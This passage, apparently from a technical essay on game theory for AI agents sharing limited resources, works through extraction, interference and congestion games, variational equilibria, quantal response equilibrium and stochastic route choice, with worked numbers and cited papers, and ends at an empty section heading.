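Taking one more unit gives an agent 1 and reduces its share of the remainder by 0.3, for a net gain of 0.7. The other nine agents lose 0.3 each, or 2.7 together, so the group loses 2. These amounts are the same however much the agents use. So each agent takes 10 units whatever the others do, which empties the pool and leaves each with 10. The group would do best by taking nothing, which would give each agent 30.

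The marginal gain is a constant 0.7 for the single agent and a constant −2 for the group. Neither can equal zero, so neither problem has an interior solution. The response to a charge is also all or nothing, since a charge of 0.69 per unit leaves every agent at 10 and a charge of 0.71 moves every agent to zero.

If the game multiplies the remainder by r and N agents share the result equally, taking one more unit changes the agent's payoff by 1 − r/N and the group's total by 1 − r. When r is between 1 and N, the first is positive and the second is negative, so the two solutions lie at opposite corners. When r is below 1, taking everything is best for both the agent and the group. When r is above N, leaving everything is best for both, so no rule is needed.

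The number of decision-makers again matters more than the number of agents. Suppose each team of five acted as one player and maximised its members' combined payoff. Each unit taken would add 1 to the team's payoff and subtract 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, so both teams would take nothing from the pool. The Nash equilibrium between the two teams would be the best joint use, even though neither team gives any weight to the other's payoff.

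In a linear game, an agent's best choice doesn't depend on what it expects the others to do, so the outcome is easy to forecast. Interpreting the agent's behavior is harder. When the best choice is the upper limit, the agent can err only by taking less, which looks the same as deliberate restraint.

### When the interior solution is the wrong one

In the *interference game*, two agents choose how intensively to use a channel, x for the first and y for the second, each between 0 and 1. The first earns x(1 − 2y) and the second earns y(1 − 2x). Each unit of use is therefore worth 1 if the other agent doesn't use the channel, 0 if the other uses it at half intensity, and a negative amount if the other uses it more than that.

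The two agents' total is x + y − 4xy. Setting both derivatives to zero gives 1 − 4y = 0 and 1 − 4x = 0, so x = y = 1/4 and the total is 0.25. But if one agent uses the channel at full intensity while the other stays silent, the total is 1.

The point (1/4, 1/4) is a *saddle*, a maximum in one direction and a minimum in another. If both agents raise their use by d, the total falls to 0.25 − 4d². If one raises its use by d and the other lowers it by d, the total rises to 0.25 + 4d². A designer who installs the same policy in both agents and tests only changes that affect both equally would find that every change lowers the total, so 1/4 would appear to be optimal.

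Self-interested agents can do much better here than the designer's calculation suggests. If the second agent is silent, the first does best at full intensity. The second then does best to stay silent, because it would lose 1 for each unit of use. This outcome is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and it also gives the highest combined payoff. The active agent does not harm the silent one, which has no earnings to lose. Reversing the roles gives another equilibrium, and there is a third at (1/2, 1/2), where both earn nothing. Each agent would rather be the active one, but if both use the resource at full intensity, each loses 1.

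The result depends on how strong the interference is. Replace the 2 in both payoffs with a number c:

| Interference c | Nash equilibrium with the highest total | Its total | Best joint use | Its total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Both at full use | 1.5 | Both at full use | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | Both at full use | 0.5 | One alone | 1 |
| 2 | One alone | 1 | One alone | 1 |

When c is below 1/2, the agents interfere little with each other, and full use is right for both. When c is above 1, an agent facing an active neighbour does best by withdrawing, which is also best for the group. Individual and group interests conflict when c is between 1/2 and 1, because interference is then harmful enough to waste the channel but too weak to make either agent withdraw. A stronger externality can therefore produce a better equilibrium, at least if the agents can settle which of them withdraws.

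Radio engineers face a version of this problem when they set the power of transmitters that interfere with each other. According to *The Extremal GDoF Gain of Optimal versus Binary Power Control* (2022), two interfering links can always reach their highest total data rate with each transmitter either fully on or fully off. With more links, intermediate power levels can do better, and in the paper's measure of capacity the improvement factor can grow with the square root of the number of links. *Optimality of binary power-control in a single cell via majorization* (2011) finds that when all links end at one receiver, the total data rate is highest with either every link on or just one.

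### Starrett's non-convexity

A set of possibilities is *convex* if it contains every mixture of any two of its members. The interference game lacks this property because the choices (1, 0) and (0, 1) each give a total of 1, but the choice halfway between them, (1/2, 1/2), gives a total of 0.

David Starrett argued in *Fundamental nonconvexities in the theory of externalities* (1972) that harmful externalities routinely create such gaps. Murty (2006), in *Externalities and Fundamental Nonconvexities*, explains the argument using a firm whose output falls as pollution rises but can never fall below zero, because the firm can always shut down. Suppose a laundry can clean 10 loads a day with no soot in the air and loses one load for each unit of soot. With 20 units of soot, it cleans none. Halfway between these two points is 5 loads with 10 units of soot, which is impossible because 10 units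 already stop all work.

This is a problem for the idea of repairing externalities by creating markets for the right to cause them, which Murty traces to Kenneth Arrow. If the laundry receives a positive price for each unit of soot it accepts, it can close down and offer to accept an unlimited amount, a difficulty Ericson and Kung (2019) also describe. If the price is zero or negative, polluters want more rights than anyone will sell, so no price balances supply and demand.

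Charges have a related problem. Murty reports a result of Baumol and Bradford that when the harm is strong enough, a tax equal to the external cost can hold an economy at a point that satisfies the first-order conditions but isn't even a local optimum. The saddle in the interference game is such a point. Each agent's external cost there is 0.5 per unit, and a charge of 0.5 reduces each agent's own marginal gain to zero.

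*Detrimental externalities and nonconvexities in the production set*, a chapter in a book on environmental policy, finds that any sufficiently strong harmful externality makes the production set nonconvex, and that in a linear economy even a minor one can. The interference game is consistent with this, since its total has a saddle for every positive c. When c is below 1/2, however, the saddle lies outside the limits, and both agents correctly go to full use. Nonconvexity is therefore a reason to compare the corners directly, but not proof that the equilibrium is bad.

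Boyd and Conley (1997), in *Fundamental nonconvexities in Arrovian markets and a Coasian solution*, attribute the failure to the design of Starrett's markets rather than to externalities. According to Murty, they argue that air and water can absorb only so much waste, so nobody could really sell unlimited rights, and that the problem disappears once the rights are limited and have owners. *Externality, Convexity and Institutions* goes further and denies any special link between harmful externalities and non-convexity. Murty concludes that the objection holds for fixed natural resources but not for pollutants whose stock can increase through production.

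Computing capacity is finite, so Boyd and Conley's objection to unlimited sales applies to it with some force. An agent with a quota of 100 requests can't sell more than 100. But such limits don't remove the saddle at (1/4, 1/4) in the interference game's total, because both choices in that game already lie between 0 and 1.

Convexity is also a condition of the *second fundamental theorem of welfare economics*, which gives the conditions under which prices and transfers can bring about any chosen efficient outcome. Perrier keeps the convexity condition in a version of the theorem for economies with advanced AI. Murty addresses non-convexity with a mechanism that uses both quantities and prices as signals. For two agents sharing one channel, a rule that lets only one transmit at a time is about the simplest quantity signal, and it achieves the best total. If they take turns, each averages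 0.5.

### A common capacity limit

In the capped pool game each agent had its own limit, but agents often share one. If several agents share 100 requests a minute, for example, what one agent can take depends on what the others have taken. An equilibrium under a shared limit is a *generalised Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent can gain by changing its own choice within what the others leave available. *NashOpt* (Bemporad, 2025) gives shared roads and limited bandwidth as examples. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) traces these games to Gérard Debreu's work in 1952. It credits J. B. Rosen with proving in 1965 that an equilibrium exists when all agents face the same limit and each payoff is concave in the agent's own choice.

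The problem is usually too many equilibria rather than none. Suppose two agents take x and y from one shared unit of capacity, so that x + y ≤ 1. The first earns 2√x and the second earns √y. Neither harms the other except by using up capacity. Each earns more by taking more, so each takes whatever the other leaves. Every split that uses the whole unit is therefore an equilibrium, because neither agent can take more and neither wants less.

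| Split (first agent, second agent) | Total payoff | First agent's shadow price | Second agent's shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.8 | 1.79 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 2.12 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 2.24 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 2.21 | 1.05 | 1.58 |

Under first come, first served, the result depends on who arrives first. If agent 1 gets everything, the total is 2. If agent 2 does, the total is 1, which is 45% of the best total. The equilibrium condition rules out only unused capacity, so it is nearly useless for predicting the outcome.

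### One shadow price for all

Each agent has its own shadow price for the common limit, which here equals its marginal gain, 1/√x for the first agent and 1/(2√y) for the second. Rosen's *normalised equilibrium* fixes the ratio between these prices in advance by giving each agent a weight. Paccagnan and colleagues describe the weights as dividing the burden of the limit among the agents. With equal weights, all agents face the same shadow price, and the equilibrium is called a *variational equilibrium*. In the example, setting 1/√x = 1/(2√y) with x + y = 1 gives x = 0.8 and y = 0.2. If the second agent has twice the first one's weight, the split is equal.

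The word "variational" comes from a test that considers changes by several agents at once. The test multiplies each agent's change by that agent's marginal gain and adds the products. At a variational equilibrium, no combination of changes that respects the common limit gives a positive sum. The equal split is a generalised Nash equilibrium, but it fails this test because moving 0.01 units from the second agent to the first gives a sum of about 0.014 − 0.007 = 0.007.

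The split of 0.8 and 0.2 also gives the highest total payoff. In *The Efficiency of Generalized Nash and Variational Equilibria*, Kulkarni (2019) proves that if each agent's payoff depends only on its own share, the conditions for a variational equilibrium are identical to those for the best joint use, with the common shadow price acting as a market price. If an operator charged 1.12 per unit and let the agents take what they liked, the agents would demand 0.8 and 0.2, which exactly fills the capacity. Kulkarni also shows that other generalised Nash equilibria can yield an arbitrarily small fraction of the highest total payoff.

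Agents don't find the common price by themselves. Kulkarni notes, citing Johari, that when a fixed capacity is divided in proportion to bids, agents always get at least 3/4 of the best total, even if they anticipate their effect on the price. In the example, the bidders end up with about 0.61 and 0.39, which yields 98% of the best total. Kulkarni also suggests a minimum price, which keeps agents with little use for the resource from taking capacity and can restore full efficiency under certain conditions.

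Analysts have practical reasons to favour the variational equilibrium. *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2026) focuses on it because the full set of generalised equilibria is hard to compute. *Distributed control and game design* (2019) gives an example with a line segment of equilibria, only one of which is variational. Kulkarni adds that an administrator who can't tell the agents apart can't charge them different prices. These reasons don't show that agents left to themselves will settle at the variational equilibrium.

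Many authors also call the variational equilibrium fair because everyone faces the same price. Hall, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria*, object that no choice of equilibrium is neutral, because moving from one to another makes some agents better off and others worse off. For example, moving from the equal split to 0.8 and 0.2 raises the first agent's payoff from 1.41 to 1.79 and lowers the second's from 0.71 to 0.45.

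The selection also depends on the units of the payoffs. If the second agent's developer doubles the agent's score to 2√y, the agent's preferences over outcomes stay the same, but the equal-price split moves to 0.5 and 0.5. This may be reasonable when payoffs are in money, because the agent is then willing to pay twice as much. But scores that developers choose for their own training runs have no common unit, and a developer could get more capacity for its agent by inflating them.

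### When one price is not enough

The efficiency result fails when one agent's share affects another's payoff other than through the common limit. Kulkarni's proof of this uses a beneficial effect. In a version with two agents, A earns 0.01 for each unit of its own share. B earns 0.02 for each unit of its own share and 1 for each unit of A's, perhaps because A's work produces data that B needs. B gains more from each unit of its own share than A does, so the variational equilibrium gives B all the capacity, for a total payoff of 0.02 per unit of capacity. Giving it all to A would yield 1.01 per unit. The equilibrium therefore achieves about 2% of the best total, and this percentage approaches zero as 0.01 and 0.02 are replaced with smaller numbers.

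An equilibrium can be efficient even when agents' use of a resource harms others. For the payoffs Kulkarni considers, which have the same form as those in the pool game, every variational equilibrium fills the capacity and is efficient if the group's total payoff is still rising when the capacity runs out. The pool game meets this condition for a common capacity of up to 46 units. With a capacity of 40, any division of the full capacity gives the group a total of 52, whether the four agents take 10 each or one takes 30, another takes 10 and two get nothing.

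With a common capacity of 60, the agents also use all of it. In the variational equilibrium each takes 15, and the group earns 48, or 91% of the most it could earn, because it would do better to leave 14 units unused. Above 73.6 the limit no longer binds, and the group again earns only 64%. The shadow price reflects only the scarcity of capacity, so it corrects for the harm only when capacity runs out before total use reaches the level that is best for the group.

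Sometimes the limit is the point at which the resource collapses. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) studies several leaders who each set an extraction rate for their own population. Each leader earns that rate multiplied by the level at which the resource settles. Another population restores the resource, because its members receive rewards for restraint when the resource is scarce. If the leaders' total extraction exceeds the rate at which this population can restore the resource, the resource falls to zero.

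When the rewards for restraint are strong, the resource is still healthy just before the point of collapse. The paper proves that there is only one equilibrium in which all leaders extract at the same rate, and in this case their total extraction equals the limit. With the paper's example values, the resource stays at about 28% of its maximum, however many leaders there are. A single leader controlling all extraction would choose the same total, so competition doesn't make the leaders worse off. When the rewards are weak, the resource declines smoothly to zero as extraction approaches the limit. The equilibrium is then interior, as in the uncapped pool game, and the resource shrinks towards zero as the number of leaders grows.

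In an intermediate case, a single leader would stay below the limit, but many leaders together reach it, and the resource settles at about 9%. Like the 15-unit cap, the limit prevents the worst result but does not produce the best one.

The protection also depends on what the leaders expect of one another. Vahmian and Paarporn prove that the resource is destroyed in infinitely many other equilibria. If the other leaders together already extract more than the limit, no leader can save the resource by cutting back alone, so none has a reason to. The paper excludes these equilibria by making the limit a constraint on every leader, and it assumes that all of them can observe the total. Agents that share a server with an unknown breaking point and no enforced quota have neither safeguard.

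## Quantal response equilibrium, where agents choose with errors

In a Nash equilibrium every agent picks a best response every time, which people often fail to do. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (Hilbe, 2011) illustrates this with the traveller's dilemma. An airline has lost the luggage of two travellers, and each separately claims between $180 and $300. The airline pays both the lower claim, then adds a small reward for the lower claimant and deducts the same amount from the higher one. Each traveller gains by undercutting the other by a dollar, so the only Nash equilibrium has both claiming $180. In an experiment with a reward of 5, around 80% of participants made the highest claim.

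*Quantal response equilibrium* (QRE), which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, builds on the idea that agents make a mistake more often when it reduces their payoff less. Agents choose better options more often but not always, and each expects the others to do the same. When the reward is small, an agent loses little by claiming too much, so QRE predicts that agents will make this mistake more often.

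### The logit formula

In the most common version of QRE, called logit, an agent chooses option a with probability

p(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(b)).

Here u(a) is the average payoff from option a, given how often the other agents choose each of their options, and the sum runs over all the agent's options b. Wright and Leyton-Brown call λ the *precision*. At λ = 0 the agent chooses every option equally often, and as λ grows its behaviour approaches an exact best response. The probabilities form an equilibrium when, for every agent, putting the other agents' probabilities into the formula returns that agent's own.

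Only differences in payoff affect the agent's choices. If one option's payoff is 1 higher than another's, the agent chooses it 2.7 times as often at λ = 1 and 20 times as often at λ = 3. The meaning of λ therefore depends on the payoff units. An analyst who switches from dollars to cents has to divide λ by 100 to describe the same behaviour, so λ = 1 in one game isn't comparable with λ = 1 in another.

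An exponential is never zero, so every option has a positive probability, even one that is worse than another option whatever the other agents do. An agent that would otherwise always choose a corner solution, such as taking the maximum, now chooses it very often, but not always.

Tatarenko and Etesami describe the same behaviour as exact optimisation of a payoff with an added bonus for spreading choices across options. The bonus is 1/λ times the *entropy* of the agent's choices, −Σ p ln p. Its marginal value becomes infinite as an option's probability approaches zero, so no agent drops an option entirely. With n options the entropy is at most ln n, so errors reduce an agent's expected payoff by at most (ln n)/λ, holding the others' behaviour fixed. For 11 options at λ = 1, this limit is about 2.4.

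### Errors are not concern for others

In the linear extraction game from Kumar and colleagues, errors can look like restraint. Each of ten agents takes a whole number of units from 0 to 10 and gains 0.7 from every unit, whatever the others do. At λ = 1, an agent is therefore about twice as likely to take 10 units as 9, 9 as 8, and so on. It takes 10 about half the time and 9.02 on average. Each agent's average payoff is 30 minus twice the average take.

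| Precision λ | Average take | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Exact choice | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 9.02 | 12.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.85 | 14.3 |
| 0 | 5 | 20 |

Agents that choose at random earn twice as much as agents that never make a mistake. Errors help because agents at the upper limit can err only by taking less. The agents still give no weight to one another's payoffs, since the formula omits the 2.7 that the other nine agents lose in total for each unit taken. If they lost 27 instead and the taker still gained 0.7, the agents would take the same amount.

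Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998) derived a similar result for public goods games, in which people choose how much of an endowment to put into a shared fund, and each unit contributed returns less than one unit to its contributor. In their model, the average contribution lies between the Nash prediction and half the endowment. Leaving a unit in the extraction game's pool is a contribution of this kind, so an average take of 9.02 corresponds to contributing 0.98 out of 10. The model has separate terms for error and altruism because either can raise contributions above the Nash level.

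### Errors in the pool game

In the pool game, agents that choose without error each choose 18.4 units. This is between the limits of 0 and 30, so an agent can err in either direction. An agent's payoff falls with the square of the distance between its choice and its best response, so the logit formula gives a bell-shaped distribution of choices around the best response, cut off at the limits. The results below are for agents that choose whole numbers.

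| Precision λ | Average take | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Exact choice | 18.4 | 8.46 |
| 1 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 16.9 | 8.65 |
| 0 | 15 | 10.0 |

Moderate errors leave the agents slightly worse off. When the total fluctuates, the earlier formula for the group's earnings gains a variance term, and the average is

52.9 − 0.025[(average total − 46)² + variance of the total].

At λ = 1, mistakes in the two directions almost cancel, so average use barely changes. But the total still fluctuates, which lowers each agent's payoff by about 0.5. The upper limit cuts off many of the excessive takes only when errors are large, and this pulls the average down towards 15. The gain from lower use then outweighs the loss from the fluctuations.

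This benefit depends on the range of choices the rules allow. Suppose the operator raises the limit from 30 to 60 units. The Nash equilibrium does not change, because taking more than 46 is never an agent's best choice. But agents that choose at random now take 30 each on average, or 120 in total, and each earns about −29 if the value of a unit can fall below zero. If the value cannot fall below zero, each earns less than 2.

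With a limit of 23 units, agents choosing at random use 11.5 units on average, which is exactly the best joint use, and each earns 12.0 out of a possible 13.2. The Nash equilibrium is still 18.4 units, so the limit helps error-prone agents a lot even though it would not affect exact optimisers.

Errors are harmful when a limit already protects the pool. Under the cap of 10 from the previous section, exact optimisers take 10 each and earn 13. Random choice lowers the average take to 5, and each agent earns 8.75 because much of the pool goes unused. Errors also reduced use from the upper limit in the linear game, but that limit was the worst level of use, while the cap here is close to the best.

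### Errors on two roads

In the two-road game, drivers who choose without error all take the variable road rather than the road with a fixed time of 1, and the average time is 1. At λ = 0, half the drivers take each road, which happens to be the split with the lowest average time, 0.75. As λ rises, drivers get better at finding the faster road and the average trip gets slower, taking 0.76 at λ = 1 and 0.82 at λ = 5.

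If the fixed road takes 3 units, however, everyone should take the variable road, and drivers who choose without error do. If drivers choose at random, half take the fixed road, and the average time rises from 1 to 1.75. Even at λ = 1, 11% of drivers take the fixed road, and the average is 1.12.

In some cases, errors help only when there are few of them. If the fixed road takes 1.8, average travel time is lowest, at 0.99, when 10% of drivers take that road. A few errors bring the group closer to that split, but at λ = 0 half the drivers take the fixed road and the average rises to 1.15.

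In each of these examples, the average choice moves towards the average of the available options as precision falls towards zero. Large errors help when that average is closer to the best joint use than the equilibrium is, and by enough to outweigh the loss from fluctuations. An analyst therefore needs to know the list of options as well as the payoffs. Knowing only that the equilibrium wastes the resource isn't enough to tell whether careless agents would waste more or less.

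The loss from fluctuations also depends on the number of agents. *Price of Anarchy for Non-atomic Congestion Games with Stochastic Demands* (Wang, Doan and Chen, 2018) shows that if many travellers choose their routes randomly and independently, the variance of the traffic on each route vanishes as each traveller's share of the total becomes negligible. The share of traffic on each route then equals the probability of choosing it. The two-road game therefore has no variance term, but in the pool game, which has only four agents, the total still varies noticeably.

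### Thresholds and sudden jumps

So far, a small change in precision has caused a small change in the outcome, but the interference game behaves differently. Suppose each of the two agents either uses the channel fully or not at all. Using it earns 1 if the other agent doesn't and −1 if the other agent does, so the average gain from using it is 1 − 2q, where q is the probability that the other agent uses it.

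At every precision λ, there is a QRE in which both agents use the channel half the time. Their combined payoff is then 0 on average, the same as if nobody used the channel. This is the only QRE up to λ = 2. Above that, there are two more, in which one agent uses the channel more often than the other.

| Precision λ | Busier agent's probability of use | Other agent's probability of use | Combined payoff |
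|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2.2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.92 |

Errors only do harm here, because random choice destroys the division into one active agent and one silent one. If the agents differ in precision, the unequal equilibria exist when the product of their two precisions exceeds 4, so a very precise agent can make up for an imprecise one. The even mix is still an equilibrium above this threshold, and the formula doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach.

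Harré, Harris and McCallum (2019), in *Singularities and Catastrophes in Economics*, describe the same transition in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. There is one QRE when both precisions are zero and three when both are infinite, so new equilibria must appear in between. The paper maps the pairs of precisions at which they appear.

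When the agents differ slightly, a small change in λ can make their behavior jump. Suppose using a silent channel is worth 1.1 to the first agent and still 1 to the second, and a collision lowers each agent's payoff by 2, as before. At λ = 3, there is an equilibrium in which the second agent uses the channel with probability 0.92 and the first with probability 0.10. As λ falls to about 2.42, these probabilities move closer together, to 0.72 and 0.31. Just below that point, this equilibrium disappears. In the only one left, the first agent uses the channel with probability 0.88 and the second with probability 0.14. A tiny loss of precision therefore reverses the agents' roles and, in this case, raises their combined payoff from 0.18 to 0.62.

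Some analysts use QRE to choose among several Nash equilibria. According to Hilbe, following the QRE continuously from random choice at λ = 0 as λ rises leads to a single Nash equilibrium. In the symmetric interference game, this path stays at the even mix, the worst of the three equilibria. When the channel is worth 1.1 to the first agent, the path leads to the efficient outcome, in which that agent transmits alone. Because a difference of 0.1 changes which equilibrium is selected, the procedure gives weak guidance about what two nearly identical programs will do.

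*Quantal Response Equilibria in Binary Choice Games on Graphs* (Leonidov, Savvateev and Semenov, 2019) studies agents that choose between two options when their payoffs depend on their neighbours' choices. If all agents are neighbours and gain from matching the majority, the group splits evenly at low precision λ. With logit errors, two more equilibria appear once λ exceeds a threshold of 1/J, where J measures how strongly an agent gains from matching. In each of these, most agents choose the same option, although neither option is better in itself. Physicists use the same equations to model magnets.

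Crowding makes J negative because agents gain from avoiding the majority. The equation for a large group then has only one solution, an even split, however precise the agents are. The agents all respond to the same average, so they choose with the same probabilities. The division into a busy agent and a quiet one occurs only when each responds to a particular other agent.

### When the same option has two names

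The logit formula gives weight to every listed option, so its predictions depend on how the analyst lists them. In the two-road game at λ = 0, listing the fixed road under two names sends two thirds of the drivers onto it instead of half. The average travel time rises from 0.75 to 0.78, or from 1.75 to 2.11 if the fixed road takes 3. At any precision λ above 0, giving an option a second name has the same effect as adding (ln 2)/λ to its payoff, which is 0.69 at λ = 1 and 0.07 at λ = 10.

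Hilbe shows that the effect can reverse a prediction. Two players each choose "high" or "low", earning 180 each if both choose high, 90 each if both choose low, and nothing if they differ. The second player can also take a safe payoff of 40, in which case the first earns 160 if it chose low and nothing if it chose high. As precision rises, the QRE leads to both players choosing high. If the safe option is listed twice, the QRE instead leads to both choosing low, although the possible outcomes and payoffs are the same. At low precision, the second player picks a duplicated safe option about half the time instead of a third, which makes low more attractive to the first player.

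Deleting exact duplicates doesn't fully solve the problem, because two options may differ only trivially. Hilbe proves that no other smooth formula avoids the problem either. Suppose a prediction never changes when someone adds copies of an option, and suppose an option has three copies. Raising the payoff of the third copy slightly leaves an old version and a new version of the option. Raising the second and third copies together leaves the same two versions, so the prediction must change by the same amount. Under a smooth formula, the effects of small changes add up, so raising the second copy must have no effect. The same argument applies to each copy, so raising all three, which is equivalent to raising the original option, has no effect either. A prediction unaffected by copies would therefore have to be unaffected by payoffs, and couldn't even distinguish an option that is worse in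 every case from a better one. Nash equilibrium avoids the problem because it isn't smooth, since a tiny change in payoffs can switch the best response completely.

Hilbe concludes that QRE is useful for analysing an already specified game but unsuitable for theoretical work where the correct list of options is unclear. Laboratory experiments usually give participants a fixed list, but the list is harder to define for software agents. If an agent has one tool that calls a cheap server and three that all call the same expensive one, the analyst could count two options or four. Under the logit formula, counting four adds (ln 3)/λ to the apparent payoff of the expensive server.

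### Drivers who misjudge travel times

Traffic engineers call their version of QRE *stochastic user equilibrium*. In *Bounding the Inefficiency of Logit-based Stochastic User Equilibrium*, Guo, Yang and Liu (2010) describe drivers who each take the route that seems fastest, but whose perceived travel times differ from the actual ones by a random error. If these errors are independent across routes and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the share of drivers on each route follows the logit formula.

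*New Formulations of the Stochastic User Equilibrium with Logit Route Choice* restates this as an ordinary equilibrium in a "perceived cost" that includes a logarithmic term. In the two-road game, travel time plus (ln share)/λ is equal on both roads. At λ = 1, 60% of drivers take the variable road, and both sums are about 0.09. The logarithm of a share goes to minus infinity as the share approaches zero, which also explains why no road stays empty.

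Guo and colleagues derive a limit on how inefficient such an equilibrium can be. Let T be the total travel time in equilibrium, T\* the lowest possible total, and D the amount of traffic. If each road's travel time is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic, then

T − T\* ≤ T/4 + kD/λ.

The term T/4 is the loss from ignoring the external cost, and on its own it gives the familiar ratio of 4/3. The other term bounds the loss from misperception. For a driver choosing among n routes, k solves k·exp(k + 1) = n − 1, which gives 0.28 for two routes, 2.63 for 100 and 4.42 for 1,000.

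To express the limit as a ratio, let η be the typical size of the perception error (its standard deviation) as a fraction of the average travel time on empty roads. Then

T/T\* ≤ (4/3)(1 + 0.78kη).

With errors of 10%, the ratio is at most 1.36 for two routes and 1.61 for 100 routes. The limit is always at least as high as for drivers who make no errors. But Guo and colleagues point out that these limits describe worst cases, and errors can reduce travel time on a particular network. In the original two-road game, for example, errors reduce average travel time from 1 to 0.75.

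The upper limit on inefficiency can also fall while actual travel times get worse. *Inefficiency of Logit-Based Stochastic User Equilibrium in a Traffic Network Under ATIS* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2011) extends the analysis to networks where some drivers have an information system. The limit, measured against the lowest actual travel time, falls as more drivers adopt the system and as it improves their perception. But in the two-road game with a fixed road of 1, better information moves drivers onto the variable road and lengthens the average trip. Reducing the worst possible loss is still worthwhile for a designer who knows little about the network, but it doesn't guarantee shorter trips.

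Guo and colleagues note that the random term can also represent things drivers care about but the analyst doesn't measure, such as a pleasant view. A driver who takes a slower road for the view hasn't made a mistake, and forcing that driver onto the faster road would do harm. Guo and colleagues therefore also compare the equilibrium with the lowest total *perceived* travel time. The same ambiguity arises with software agents whenever the analyst's payoff leaves out something the agent's developer cares about, such as reliability.

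### Small errors with a hard limit

Another way to relax exact choice is to assume that agents accept any option nearly as good as the best. This rules out large errors, which the logit formula only makes rare. Massicot and Langbort (2024), in *On Network Congestion Reduction Using Public Signals Under Boundedly Rational User Equilibria*, study drivers who accept routes up to ε slower than the fastest. On parallel roads, the average trip then takes at most ε longer than in the exact equilibrium. On a general network, the extra time is at most a multiple of ε that depends on the network.

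In their example, drivers can choose between three routes that each take 1 unit of time in the exact equilibrium. If all drivers take the middle route, which shares links with the other two, it takes 2 units and the others take 1.5. Each driver could save only 0.5 by switching routes, but their trip takes 1 unit longer than in the exact equilibrium because the drivers' errors slow one another down. Longer chains of such networks give larger multiples, with no upper limit.

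Errors also harm agents who don't make them. Suppose some drivers cross a chain of N such networks while others make local trips within a single network. If the local drivers tolerate a loss of ε and all take the middle route, each of them loses 2ε compared with the exact equilibrium. The long-distance drivers lose Nε, even though they take the fastest route available.

Massicot and Langbort measure the extra travel time as a difference because the price of anarchy, which is a ratio, can be large even when the loss is trivial. For example, if two roads have fixed travel times of 0.01 and 0.0001, a driver who tolerates a loss of 0.01 may take the slower one. The trip then takes 100 times as long as necessary, but the difference is only 0.0099.

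In *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, Cheng and Jiang (2026) study how far a small tolerance can move the result in either direction. Their drivers accept routes that take up to 1 + ε times as long as the fastest. One example places ten copies of the two-road game in a row. In the exact equilibrium, everyone takes the variable road each time, and the journey takes 10. If each driver instead takes the fixed road in exactly one of the ten places, with equal numbers doing so in each, the journey takes 9.1, while the fastest route takes 9. Each driver's route is then about 1% slower than the fastest, but everyone arrives 9% sooner than in the exact equilibrium.

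The same tolerance can also increase total travel time. For small ε, the largest possible change is about √(dε) in either direction, where d describes how steeply delays rise with traffic (1 for linear delays, 2 for quadratic). With linear delays and a tolerance of 1%, by the exact formulas, total travel time can fall by up to 8.6% or rise by up to 11%. An operator who assigns the routes can aim for the lower end of this range, while agents choosing among nearly equal routes might end up anywhere in it.

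The effect of tolerance also depends on the network's shape. In *series-parallel* networks, which consist only of pieces joined end to end or side by side, a tolerance of 1% can raise total travel time by at most 1%. The same tolerance can lower total travel time by about 1% for each link on the longest route, which explains the large reduction in the chain of ten. On general networks, if delays can rise arbitrarily steeply, even a tiny tolerance can remove almost all the travel time. This may be relevant to servers that slow down abruptly near capacity, although the result describes specially constructed networks.

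None of these limits applies directly to QRE. In the two-road game where the fixed road always takes 3, drivers on that road at λ = 1 take more than three times as long as the others, which a tolerance of 1% would rule out.

### Estimating λ for AI agents

Analysts have to infer the precision λ from behaviour because it isn't visible in an agent's code. They typically use *maximum likelihood*, choosing the λ that makes the observed choices most probable. In the linear extraction game, this is the λ whose predicted average take matches the observed average. An observed average of 9.02 gives an estimate of λ = 1.

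Fitting the model always produces an estimate of precision, whether or not the agents behave as the model assumes. Suppose every agent takes exactly 8 units in every round. The estimate is then about 0.54, and at that precision agents should take 10 units 32% of the time and 8 units only 15% of the time. The agents are clearly doing something other than making random errors, though the average alone wouldn't show it. They may be following a rule or sparing the pool.

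The shape of the distribution tests QRE only if the analyst fixes the form of the errors in advance. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok showed that if each option may have its own error distribution, QRE can reproduce any pattern of choices in a single game. A close fit to one game is therefore weak evidence for QRE. Leonidov and colleagues give this as their reason for assuming that errors follow the same distribution for both options.

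A stronger test estimates λ in one game and uses it, without adjustment, to predict behaviour in another. The pool game suits this test because raising the upper limit from 30 to 60 leaves the Nash equilibrium at 18.4 but reverses the effect of large errors on average use. Agents that make large errors would take less than 18.4 on average under the lower limit and more under the higher one, while agents that take harm to others into account would take less than 18.4 under either limit.

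Language models have a setting, *temperature*, that resembles λ. A model scores each possible next token and chooses one with probability proportional to the exponential of its score divided by the temperature. This is the logit formula with 1/temperature in place of λ. However, the scores measure how likely each continuation is according to the model's training, not the payoffs of the game. A model at temperature zero always produces its highest-scoring token, so it might make the same mistake every time in the pool game, taking 15 units whatever the others do. Lowering the temperature makes an agent more predictable, but it raises λ only to the extent that the model already tends to favour the better options.

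QRE also assumes that agents correctly anticipate how often the others err. Wright and Leyton-Brown describe alternatives that drop this assumption. In the *level-k* model, a level-0 agent follows a simple rule such as choosing at random, a level-1 agent best-responds to level-0 agents, a level-2 agent best-responds to level-1 agents, and so on. In the pool game, random choice averages 15 units, so a level-1 agent takes 23.5. Four such agents take 94, which pushes the value of a unit just below zero. Level-2 agents expect this and take 10.75 each, which gives the group more than 99% of the best total. Level-3 agents take almost 30 each. One more step of reasoning can move the group from nearly the best outcome to one of the worst, and neither outcome resembles a QRE.

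### Errors that copies share

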